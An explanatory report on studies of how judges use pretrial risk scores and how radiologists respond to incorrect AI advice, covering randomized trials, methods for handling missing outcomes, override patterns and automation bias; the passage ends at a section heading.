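An analysis published in 2025 covers 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The preprint gives the number of cases in which the judge and the framework agreed.

| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Framework chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
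| Framework chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

In about seven out of ten disagreements in each column, the framework recommended a harsher decision than the judge made. When the judge saw the framework's advice, he imposed cash bail in 52% of the cases where it recommended cash bail, compared with 43% when he didn't see it. He chose a signature bond in 89% of the cases where it recommended one, compared with 85% without the advice. These differences almost cancelled out, and about a quarter of defendants received cash bail whether or not he saw the advice. As in Virginia, the tool affected which defendants got the harsher decision more than how many did.

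Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who was later arrested for a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested for one if released on a signature bond. Showing the judge the advice did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the framework recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and found no clear sign that the judge was choosing the right recommendations to override.

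This result needs to be read with some care because the published figures concern new crime, whereas Hanson chose between a signature bond and cash bail mainly by considering whether the defendant would return to court. The analysis also uses the framework's recommendation, which he said mattered less to him than the scores.

### Why random assignment solves the missing-outcome problem

Nobody knows how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so researchers can't count all of the judge's mistakes. Random assignment still lets them compare the number of mistakes in the two halves.

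Let Y be 1 if a defendant would be arrested for a new crime after release on a signature bond, and 0 otherwise. "Released" here means that the judge chose a signature bond. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, so

misclassification rate = P(Y=1, released) + P(Y=0, cash bail)

Researchers can count the first kind from arrest records, but not the second. However, everyone with Y=0 either gets a signature bond or gets cash bail, which means that

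P(Y=0, cash bail) = P(Y=0) − P(Y=0, released)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

misclassification rate = P(Y=1, released) + P(Y=0) − P(Y=0, released)

The only unknown left is P(Y=0), the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the case numbers split defendants at random, this share is the same in both halves, apart from chance. It cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

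difference = [P(Y=1, released, with score) − P(Y=1, released, without score)] − [P(Y=0, released, with score) − P(Y=0, released, without score)]

Here each probability is a share of the cases in its own half, and every term concerns people whom the judge released.

Suppose that each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 180 are arrested again and 570 are not. With the score, he releases 740, of whom 165 are arrested again and 575 are not. The score prevents 15 mistaken releases. It also leads him to release five more harmless people, so five fewer receive cash bail unnecessarily, which makes 20 fewer mistakes in total. The reduction of five is the same however many defendants are harmless, provided that both halves have the same number. If 700 in each half are harmless, unnecessary cash bail falls from 130 cases to 125. If 750 are harmless, it falls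 from 180 to 175.

The argument holds only if the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the bail decision, which is doubtful in Dane County for two reasons. Hanson usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision in front of the defendant. The score could also affect supervision after release. Greiner and colleagues report that the county's pretrial office used the framework's recommended level of supervision in cases with a printout and its own judgement in the others, unless the commissioner specified a level. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave supervision out of their analysis, so if the framework's levels prevented some crimes, their method would wrongly attribute that effect to the judge's bail decisions.

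### Why the score alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which the framework made the decision. Researchers know what it would have recommended in every case, but not always whether that recommendation was right.

In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the framework's recommendation, his decision matched it 659 times. Matching decisions are either both right or both wrong, so the comparison depends on the other 284 cases. In 195 of these, the framework recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the framework recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, and nobody knows what would have happened on a signature bond.

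If 60 of the 195 were arrested for a new crime, the framework would have been right about those 60 and wrong about the other 135, giving it 75 more mistakes than the judge. If the remaining 89 defendants were all harmless, the framework would gain 89 correct decisions and finish with 14 fewer mistakes than the judge, but if all 89 would have offended, it would finish with 164 more. The data cannot show where in this range the true figure lies.

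In the same example, however, the framework would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on at least 46 more people than the judge did. It would have imposed it on 135 people whom the judge spared, and could have spared at most 89 people on whom the judge imposed it.

In the other half of the trial, where the judge saw the framework's advice, he imposed cash bail against it in 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% when he did not see it. Because the two halves contain similar defendants, the researchers can narrow the range by using the half that leaves fewer outcomes unknown.

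The trial's actual results resemble the example. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the framework alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally too uncertain to show which did better. For non-white defendants, the framework's total error rate for new crime was also significantly higher than the unaided judge's. The preprint reports that the framework made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, whether or not he saw its advice.

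For new crime, the unaided judge was clearly better than the framework if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. The framework was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

Much of the difference between Hanson and the framework may come from the county's choice of thresholds, since the framework recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants and he imposed it on about 25%. The result therefore does not show that Hanson predicted crime better than the PSA. A less strict framework using the same scores would have recommended less unnecessary cash bail, but it would also have missed more people who went on to offend. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are simple enough for people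 to understand.

### When to show the advice and when to follow it

Advice that does not help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore searched for a rule, based on the PSA's three results, for when to give the judge the recommendation. They excluded rules that switched back and forth as risk increased, such as showing the recommendation at a score of 3, hiding it at 4 and showing it again at 5.

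The best rule was to show the recommendation only when the violence flag was on and both six-point scores were relatively high. Compared with never showing the recommendation, this rule would have reduced the misclassification rate by 0.01, or about 10 mistakes per 1,000 cases. The court would still have to score every defendant to find out which cases qualified.

The researchers also looked for a rule on when the judge should follow the framework. This was harder, because the data give only a range for how well the framework would do alone. They assumed the worst end of the range, so that the judge would give up his own decision only with strong evidence that the framework was better. The resulting rule was again to follow the framework only for people with the flag and relatively high scores. The estimated improvement in the worst case was only about 4 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases.

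These rules fit the cases where the score seems to have influenced the court most. In the first year, 57% of defendants with the flag received a signature bond when the court had no printout, compared with 43% when it did. For defendants without the flag, the figure was about 75% either way. Since Hanson said he paid little attention to the flag, he may have been reacting to the long criminal records that such defendants tend to have, which the printout showed more clearly.

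### Testing a language model as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta. They gave it each defendant's PSA inputs and asked for a yes-or-no recommendation on cash bail. They set the model to give the same answer whenever it received the same prompt. Their method works for any system whose recommendation they can compute in every case, so they could compare the model with the judge without a new trial.

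Llama 3 recommended substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, overall and in every group the researchers examined. The differences in mistaken releases were generally not significant.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since, but no test of a newer model on these cases seems to have been published. A newer model might still do poorly, because the prompt included only the PSA's inputs and left out the police account and the lawyers' arguments. A model's yes-or-no answer also depends on the risk threshold it applies, so a different prompt might have made Llama 3's answers less harsh without improving its predictions.

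### The final evaluation

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. The researchers found that the score again moved decisions modestly towards the framework's recommendations, and they illustrate this with defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime.

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
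|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Most of the people who lost a signature bond therefore faced fairly low cash bail. The first-year data show the court becoming more lenient with lower-scoring defendants. Among those with a new-crime score of 3, the share receiving signature bonds rose from 79% to 87%.

None of this had a detectable effect on outcomes for defendants. In cases with the PSA, 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% without it. There was also no significant change in missed court dates, new violent crime, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness. The county had become interested in risk scores partly because of concern about racial disparities.

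The trial could still have missed a small benefit. The 1,891 interim cases were about 40% of the total, which implies roughly 4,700 cases. With that many, chance could move the difference in new arrests by about two and a half percentage points in either direction. A large reduction in crime is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a reduction of one percentage point in new arrests.

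The interim report found that bail amounts varied less when the court had the printout. This is a possible benefit, because similar defendants might have been treated more alike, even if the decisions were no more accurate. But the median bail was zero and the largest was $1 million, so a few extreme cases could account for much of the difference.

### Weak prediction or ineffective bail

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect and say that neither is certain. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those scored as more likely to miss court did so only modestly more often. The results for new crime and violent crime were similar.

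Evidence from another county gives this explanation some support. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) rated the PSA as poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native American people.

However, the Dane County comparison may make the PSA look less accurate than it was. People with high scores received cash bail more often, so they may have spent less time out of jail and had fewer chances to miss court or commit a crime. The court may also have kept the most dangerous of them in jail throughout, which would leave them out of the comparison.

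A useful score could also have failed to help because Hanson already knew most of the information it provided. He said that its inputs included most of the factors he considered important. Even without the printout, he gave signature bonds to 86% of defendants with a new-crime score of 2 and 41% of those with a score of 6. The PSA could improve his decisions only where it provided new information or helped him weigh the same facts better.

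Danser and colleagues' other explanation is that bail itself did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or commit a new crime under one bail decision, such as a signature bond, but not under another, such as low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If this is right, even a much better score would have had little effect. Suppose that showing the score changes the bail decision for 100 out of 1,000 defendants, and that 5% of those 100, or five people, behave differently as a result. Some of the new decisions will be more lenient and others harsher, so their effects on crime will partly cancel out. A trial of this size would be very unlikely to detect the effect that remains.

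The 5% estimate is less secure than the comparison between the two halves of the trial, because it concerns how the same person would behave under two different decisions, and researchers can observe only what followed the decision that was made. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that such conclusions generally require stronger assumptions than their own method does.

Counting correct decisions also has a weakness. The method treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond, even someone who would pay the bail and commit the same crime. A judge who became better at predicting crime could therefore make more "correct" decisions without preventing any crime.

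If the PSA predicts badly, a better score might help a county reduce missed court dates, but if bail rarely changes behaviour, the county should look for something that does. Dane County introduced text message reminders of court dates in 2017 and made them compulsory for supervised defendants in 2018, but this trial was not designed to measure their effect.

### Would other judges respond the same way?

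The results come from one county and mostly from one commissioner. Hanson was enthusiastic about the PSA, but another judge might ignore it or follow it every time. The score was also simple, based on nine facts, and a more accurate tool might have been more useful to the court.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores the first of these limits by simulating different judges on the Dane County data. The simulated judges vary in how readily they move from the original decision towards the PSA's advice, which changes the estimated effect of providing it. A trial's result therefore depends on who the judges are. However, the judges' responsiveness is assumed in the simulations, and only trials with more judges can show how much real judges differ.

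Some of the same researchers have run further trials elsewhere. *Triage Score* (2026) describes one of them, which randomised by defendant in four Utah counties. Someone arrested several times had a PSA in every case or in none, which avoided one of the problems with the Dane County trial.

Utah's judges also made their first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw. This makes it more reasonable to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. But a trial without hearings cannot show whether judges make better decisions when they can question the lawyers and see the defendant.

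## Judges who override bail scores: when their departures help

Studies of larger courts can compare dozens of judges and show how much they differ in their use of a score, which the Dane County trial could not. In one city, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the score alone would have, and about one in ten did better.

### New York's judges against an algorithm

New York City assigns bail cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to work around missing outcomes. They started with the people lenient judges had released, whose behaviour after release is on record. Their algorithm then chose which of these people to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.

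Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 130 of them miss court, so jailing 100 more people prevented 20 missed court dates. If the algorithm picks the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judge's 900, and 50 of those missed court, jailing them would have prevented 50 missed court dates. Whether these 100 people missed court is known because the lenient judge released them all.

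Kleinberg and colleagues found that the extra people strict judges jailed, compared with lenient judges, came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If strict judges ranked defendants as the algorithm does, these extra people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. Instead, many of them would probably have come back to court if released.

The 2018 published version of "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulates a policy in which the algorithm decides every case. The policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, but the policy reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while narrowing racial disparities.

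A city could not achieve both percentages in full. They are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because an algorithm that decided every case would release some people whom the judges jailed. Both percentages also assume that the algorithm decides alone. If judges can override it, the gains depend on which recommendations they reject.

### Whether the judges were mistaken or had other aims

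A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may know something about him that isn't in the record. Judges may also care more about violence than about missed court dates, or be reluctant to jail the young, as in Virginia. These possibilities make it hard to call any single decision a mistake. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) addresses this objection.

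In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) derived a statistical test for mistakes that a judge's preferences and private information cannot explain. Suppose a judge releases many defendants from Group A, and 30% of them miss court. She jails many from Group B, and the records of more lenient judges show that at most 20% of those she jailed would have missed court. If she releases people below some level of risk and jails those above it, that level must be at least 30% to fit her decisions in Group A and at most 20% to fit those in Group B. No single level fits both, however much she dislikes missed court dates and whatever else she knows about the defendants.

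Courthouse News quotes Rambachan's estimate that "at least 20% of judges" in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes. The estimate is a minimum because the test identifies a judge only if none of the preferences it allows could explain her decisions. The test also depends on an assumption about which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences. If the judge in the example had a legitimate reason to be stricter with Group B at the same risk, her decisions would no longer be inconsistent.

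### A city where judges overrode 18% of recommendations

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined how judges respond to a risk score, which neither New York study did. They used 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had provided risk scores since the mid-2000s, so the judges were not reacting to a new tool.

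The tool rates each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and again for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention whenever the rating for a new arrest is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

The judge's report also contains facts that the tool does not use, including the defendant's race, address and telephone number, and a detailed description of the charges. Pretrial staff can add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, and did so in about 10% of cases.

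Judges in this city generally decide before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing itself is held by video and takes less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of what the judges saw. The law requires judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so it is more reasonable to assess them on those outcomes alone.

Judges overrode the tool in about 12% of cases where it recommended release and in 54% of cases where it recommended detention. They still paid some attention to it, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detain.

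### Comparing each judge with the score at the same release rate

A judge may override a score because she is more lenient in general, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second reason depends on skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with a rule that releases the same share of defendants. For a judge who releases 80%, the rule releases the 80% with the lowest scores.

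Let M be the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and let S be the same share under the rule. The effect of her discretion is

M − S

which is positive if she does worse than the score. A judge who is simply more lenient, but ranks defendants as the score does, gets zero. In Dane County, by contrast, the comparison mixed prediction with strictness.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants. A rule based only on the scores would release the 800 with the lowest scores, but she jails 100 of them and releases 100 people with higher scores instead. If 12 of the people she jails would have committed misconduct and 22 of the higher scorers she releases do, her overrides add ten cases. If she can tell which high scorers are safe to release, so that only eight of them commit misconduct, her overrides prevent four cases.

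Researchers can't observe whether the 12 would have committed misconduct if released, because the judge jailed them. Angelova and colleagues again used lenient judges, some of whom release nearly everyone with a low score. For each cutoff on the score, they plotted every judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 13.8% if judges released everyone the tool recommended releasing, and 14.7% if they released all defendants.

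The results therefore depend on how the researchers extrapolate. Without the near-random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the score.

### Most judges did worse than the score

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had a higher rate of misconduct among the defendants they released than the score would have had at the same release rate. The figure was 87% when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges beyond that point. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

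Judges' other aims do not seem to explain why most of them did worse than the score. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes. In every group of defendants they examined, whether by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the score. A more complex machine learning model would have done better than 95% of judges.

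A more surprising but much less certain estimate is that 69% of judges did worse than chance, meaning they could have had a lower misconduct rate by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The estimate also implies that the people the judges jailed were, on average, safer than those they released. The evidence for that is a misconduct rate of 15.9% among released defendants, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

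Even if the estimate is right, releasing everyone would lower the rate of offending among released defendants but not the number of offences. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those offended, which is about 132 people per 1,000 cases. If all 1,000 were released and 14.7% offended, the total would be 147.

The differences between judges seem too consistent to be luck. The researchers split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse than the score's in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

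### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, so encouraging every judge to override less would not make the weaker judges more like the better ones. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, although the researchers could not say why.

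Both groups also treated the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers built a "predicted judge" for each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two predicted judges performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the score. But the better judges did better than their predicted version, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. A minority of judges therefore seem to get useful information from facts outside the score, even though judges as a group mostly add noise.

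Some of the differences concerned facts printed in the report.

| Fact that the score ignores | Weaker judges, compared with better ones | Does it predict misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | Less likely to release | Not much |
| No telephone number | Less likely to release | Not much |
| Violent charge with an adult victim | More likely to release | Yes |
| Aggravating factor noted by pretrial staff | More likely to release | Yes |

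Judges may give an out-of-state address so much weight because it sounds like a good reason to expect a missed court date. But teaching judges what this table shows would probably not be enough, because most of the added misconduct under the weaker judges seems to come from inconsistency, which a list of facts would not fix. Those judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the score, and their habitual use of all the recorded facts, including those in the table, accounted for only about one point of that.

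Some of the inconsistency came from judges reacting to other defendants' cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Among all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall, which suggests that the judges did not choose the additional people to jail very well.

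The groups also chose different conditions of release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. The better judges were about 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. This complicates the claim that the better judges predict better, because if treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, their misconduct rates would be lower even if their predictions were no better. The public would benefit either way, but a court training its other judges would need to know whether to teach prediction or the choice of conditions.

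Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about money bail. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic facts, especially race. This fits the court records, but the sample is small, and judges may not know what influences them.

It would be hard to let only the better judges override the score, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble, and adding to the score the facts that the better judges use. If a future score included aggravating factors, judges would have less reason to override it.

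### Advice and the fear of blame in Kentucky

Besides trying to predict correctly, a judge may think about who will be blamed if a released defendant commits a crime. Researchers can study this in Kentucky because the state changed the advice given to judges without changing the prediction.

Before June 2011, the state's judges received a risk prediction for each defendant. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail when the predicted risk was below a cutoff. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendation and found that lenient bail decisions rose by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), a plain-language account of the research, stresses that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions stayed the same.

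Albright's explanation is that a lenient recommendation makes mistakes less costly to the judge. Suppose a judge considers the personal cost of releasing someone who reoffends to be C, and the cost of jailing a defendant to be J. If p is the chance of reoffending, she releases when p × C is less than J, or

p < J/C

If C is five times J, the judge releases people whose risk is below 20%. If official advice to release would protect her from part of the blame, C might fall to four times J, and the threshold would rise to 25%. She would then release a defendant with a 22% risk, although she had learned nothing new about him.

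Stevenson and Doleac suggested the same motive for the shorter rape sentences in Virginia. The Kentucky evidence is stronger because the judges there already had the prediction. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. A judge might also use a recommendation to learn what her colleagues or the state consider normal, or to avoid having to interpret a number.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges in competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before they were on the ballot. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This pattern is consistent with the idea that recommendations can protect judges from blame, which would make rejecting advice to detain someone feel riskier when voters are paying attention. Misconduct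 rates changed little, so public pressure reduced this kind of override without making decisions noticeably more accurate.

### Effects that faded in Kentucky and Texas

According to Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Megan Stevenson's 2018 evaluation of Kentucky showed that judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply as official support for it waned. This is compatible with Albright's result, since a recommendation can strongly affect cases near a cutoff at first and still matter little statewide several years later.

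In Travis County, Texas, the effects disappeared much sooner, within two months. The county introduced its risk assessment policy overnight, so *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) could compare cases just before and just after the change. Releases on bonds that required no money initially rose by 6.5%, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%.

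Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was some suggestive evidence that nonviolent crime did. A comparison around a single date is most convincing close to that date, because the mix of cases and the county's other policies can change later. It is therefore somewhat less certain that the effect vanished than that it existed.

Virginia's judges also followed their tool less as time passed. An evaluation that covers only the first few months after a court adopts a score may therefore measure a temporary effect. If judges stop following a score because they have learned where it fails, their later overrides should be better than their earlier ones. If they have returned to old habits because official encouragement stopped, there is no reason to expect an improvement. We cannot tell from the release rates in Sloan and colleagues' study which explanation is right.

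### Citing a score to justify a decision

Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. He also interviewed pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and watched 50 hours of bond court in one of the counties. The American Bar Foundation supported his research.

He found that judges used scores selectively, citing them to justify punitive decisions. This helped them manage conflicting demands. They had heavy caseloads and few resources, and they worked under public scrutiny. The law also required them to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions. A judge who wanted to detain someone could point to a high score as an objective reason.

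In Kentucky, the score's recommendation seems to have made it easier for judges to release people, while the judges Esthappan studied used scores to defend strict decisions. Both results suggest that judges value a score partly for the protection it gives them. Whether a score makes judges more lenient or stricter may depend on whether it recommends release or detention, and on what they already wanted to do.

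Agreement between judges and scores is hard to interpret. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. Some may have followed the recommendation, while others may have decided first and cited the score only when it matched their decision. The two look the same in court records, although only judges who followed the recommendation would pass on the tool's mistakes.

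Esthappan also cites research in which court staff adjusted the inputs to get a score closer to their own opinion. If the judge then followed that score, a researcher would record agreement with the tool, even though staff had in effect already overridden it.

The interviews cannot show how often any of this happens, because the judges described their own behaviour and Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience.

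### Experiments with a score and without one

Experiments can record what people predict without a score, which court files seldom show. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score, so on average their departures from it made predictions less accurate. Seeing the score also raised participants' risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

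In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi found that a machine's advice had only a small effect on participants' predictions. The effect may depend on when people receive the advice, because someone who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. A judge who reads the score along with the rest of the file has not yet committed to an answer.

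The participants in both experiments were not judges. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's sentencing study did use judges, and *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* gives the figures behind its result:

| Defendant in the written case | Jailed without risk information | Jailed with risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |

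The judges were harsher on affluent defendants without the risk information, but harsher on poor defendants with it. The information lowered the jailing rate for affluent defendants and raised it for poor ones, each by about 15 percentage points, so a study that looked only at the overall rate would have found almost no effect.

### Why systematic reviews rate the evidence as weak

In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues published a systematic review of how risk assessment tools affect detention and release. Across the studies they pooled, jurisdictions that adopted a tool placed slightly fewer people in custody. But the reduction was no longer statistically significant once they removed the studies with a high risk of bias, and they rated the strength of the evidence as low.

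Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rely heavily on a newer review by Lawson and colleagues (2024) when discussing how tools affect decisions. They conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They also note that judges often override the scores and that little research shows when overriding them improves decisions.

Much of the evidence is weak because courts rarely introduce a score on its own. A county may start using one in the same year that it restricts cash bail and hires more pretrial staff. If the jail population then falls by 10%, comparing the years before and after cannot show how much of the fall is due to the score. Comparing the county with a similar one that made the other changes without adopting a score would help, but such counties are hard to find. Random assignment deals with the problem, though few courts have agreed to it.

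Many studies also measure only how many people go to jail. Suppose a tool leads judges to release 50 more people per 1,000. The jail population falls by the same number whoever those 50 are, but few of them will get into trouble if they are the safest people in jail, and many more may if judges override the tool mainly for the wrong defendants.

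## Experiments in which radiologists were shown wrong advice

Radiology researchers can avoid the missing outcomes that affect studies of bail by using old images from patients whose diagnosis is now known. They can also choose which images come with wrong advice.

These experiments are called reader studies. Ideally, the same radiologists read the same images with no advice, with correct advice and with deliberately wrong advice, waiting several weeks between readings so that they forget the images. Most studies leave out at least one of these conditions, which limits what their results can show.

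### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign finding that usually needs an early repeat scan, 4 a suspicious finding that normally needs a biopsy, and 5 a finding very likely to be cancer. Category 0 means the examination is incomplete, and 6 that a biopsy has already proved cancer. An error of one step may delay a biopsy if a 4 is rated as a 3, but it changes nothing for the patient if a 1 is rated as a 2.

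| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no readings without advice, a limit the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. People often describe the results as a fall in accuracy caused by bad advice, but some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than the other 28.

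The table also shows that even when the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave a different rating about one time in five. If the percentages describe the last 40 mammograms, a typical inexperienced reader corrected two or three of the 12 wrong suggestions and rejected about six of the 28 right ones. That left about 25 correct ratings, when copying every suggestion would have given 28. A very experienced reader corrected five or six wrong suggestions and rejected five right ones, ending with about as many correct ratings as copying would have given.

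Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on a measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, this mistake leads to unnecessary tests more often than to missed cancers.

The researchers, not working software, supplied the advice, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The 30% error rate was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. The results could look better or worse than real practice, because readers who notice many bad suggestions may start to distrust them all, while ten correct suggestions at the start may have encouraged trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

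### The same chest X-rays with and without advice

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) included readings without advice. Six radiologists each read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The researchers left one radiologist out of the analysis for not fully believing the cover story.

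The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray came with an invented AI result of "normal" or "abnormal". The result was wrong for 12 of the 90 X-rays, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal. This 13% error rate is closer to what real software might produce on such a set.

The researchers also told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the hospital file or that it would be deleted. In the last session, they drew a box around the suspicious area on each image labelled abnormal.

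| Session | Cancers missed (four images labelled normal) | False alarms (eight images labelled abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

This is stronger evidence of automation bias. The radiologists almost never missed these four cancers on their own, so the X-rays showed enough to contradict the label. Correct labels made the radiologists more accurate.

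The effects of how the advice was presented are much less certain. Five radiologists reading four images make only 20 readings, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings. Telling radiologists that the result would be deleted reduced false alarms by a statistically significant amount, but the reduction in missed cancers could have been chance. The box reduced missed cancers by a statistically significant amount, but the reduction in false alarms could have been chance.

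Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with AI when there is a record of it, since agreeing seems safer if a patient later sues. A similar fear of blame may have influenced bail judges in Kentucky. The radiologists knew they were in an experiment and could not be sued, so the effect might be larger in a hospital.

The improvement with boxes is harder to explain, because the four cancer images labelled normal had no box. The researchers think the boxes may have saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for these four. The session with boxes always came last, so practice with the images or the task could also explain the improvement.

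### Explanations and warnings made little difference

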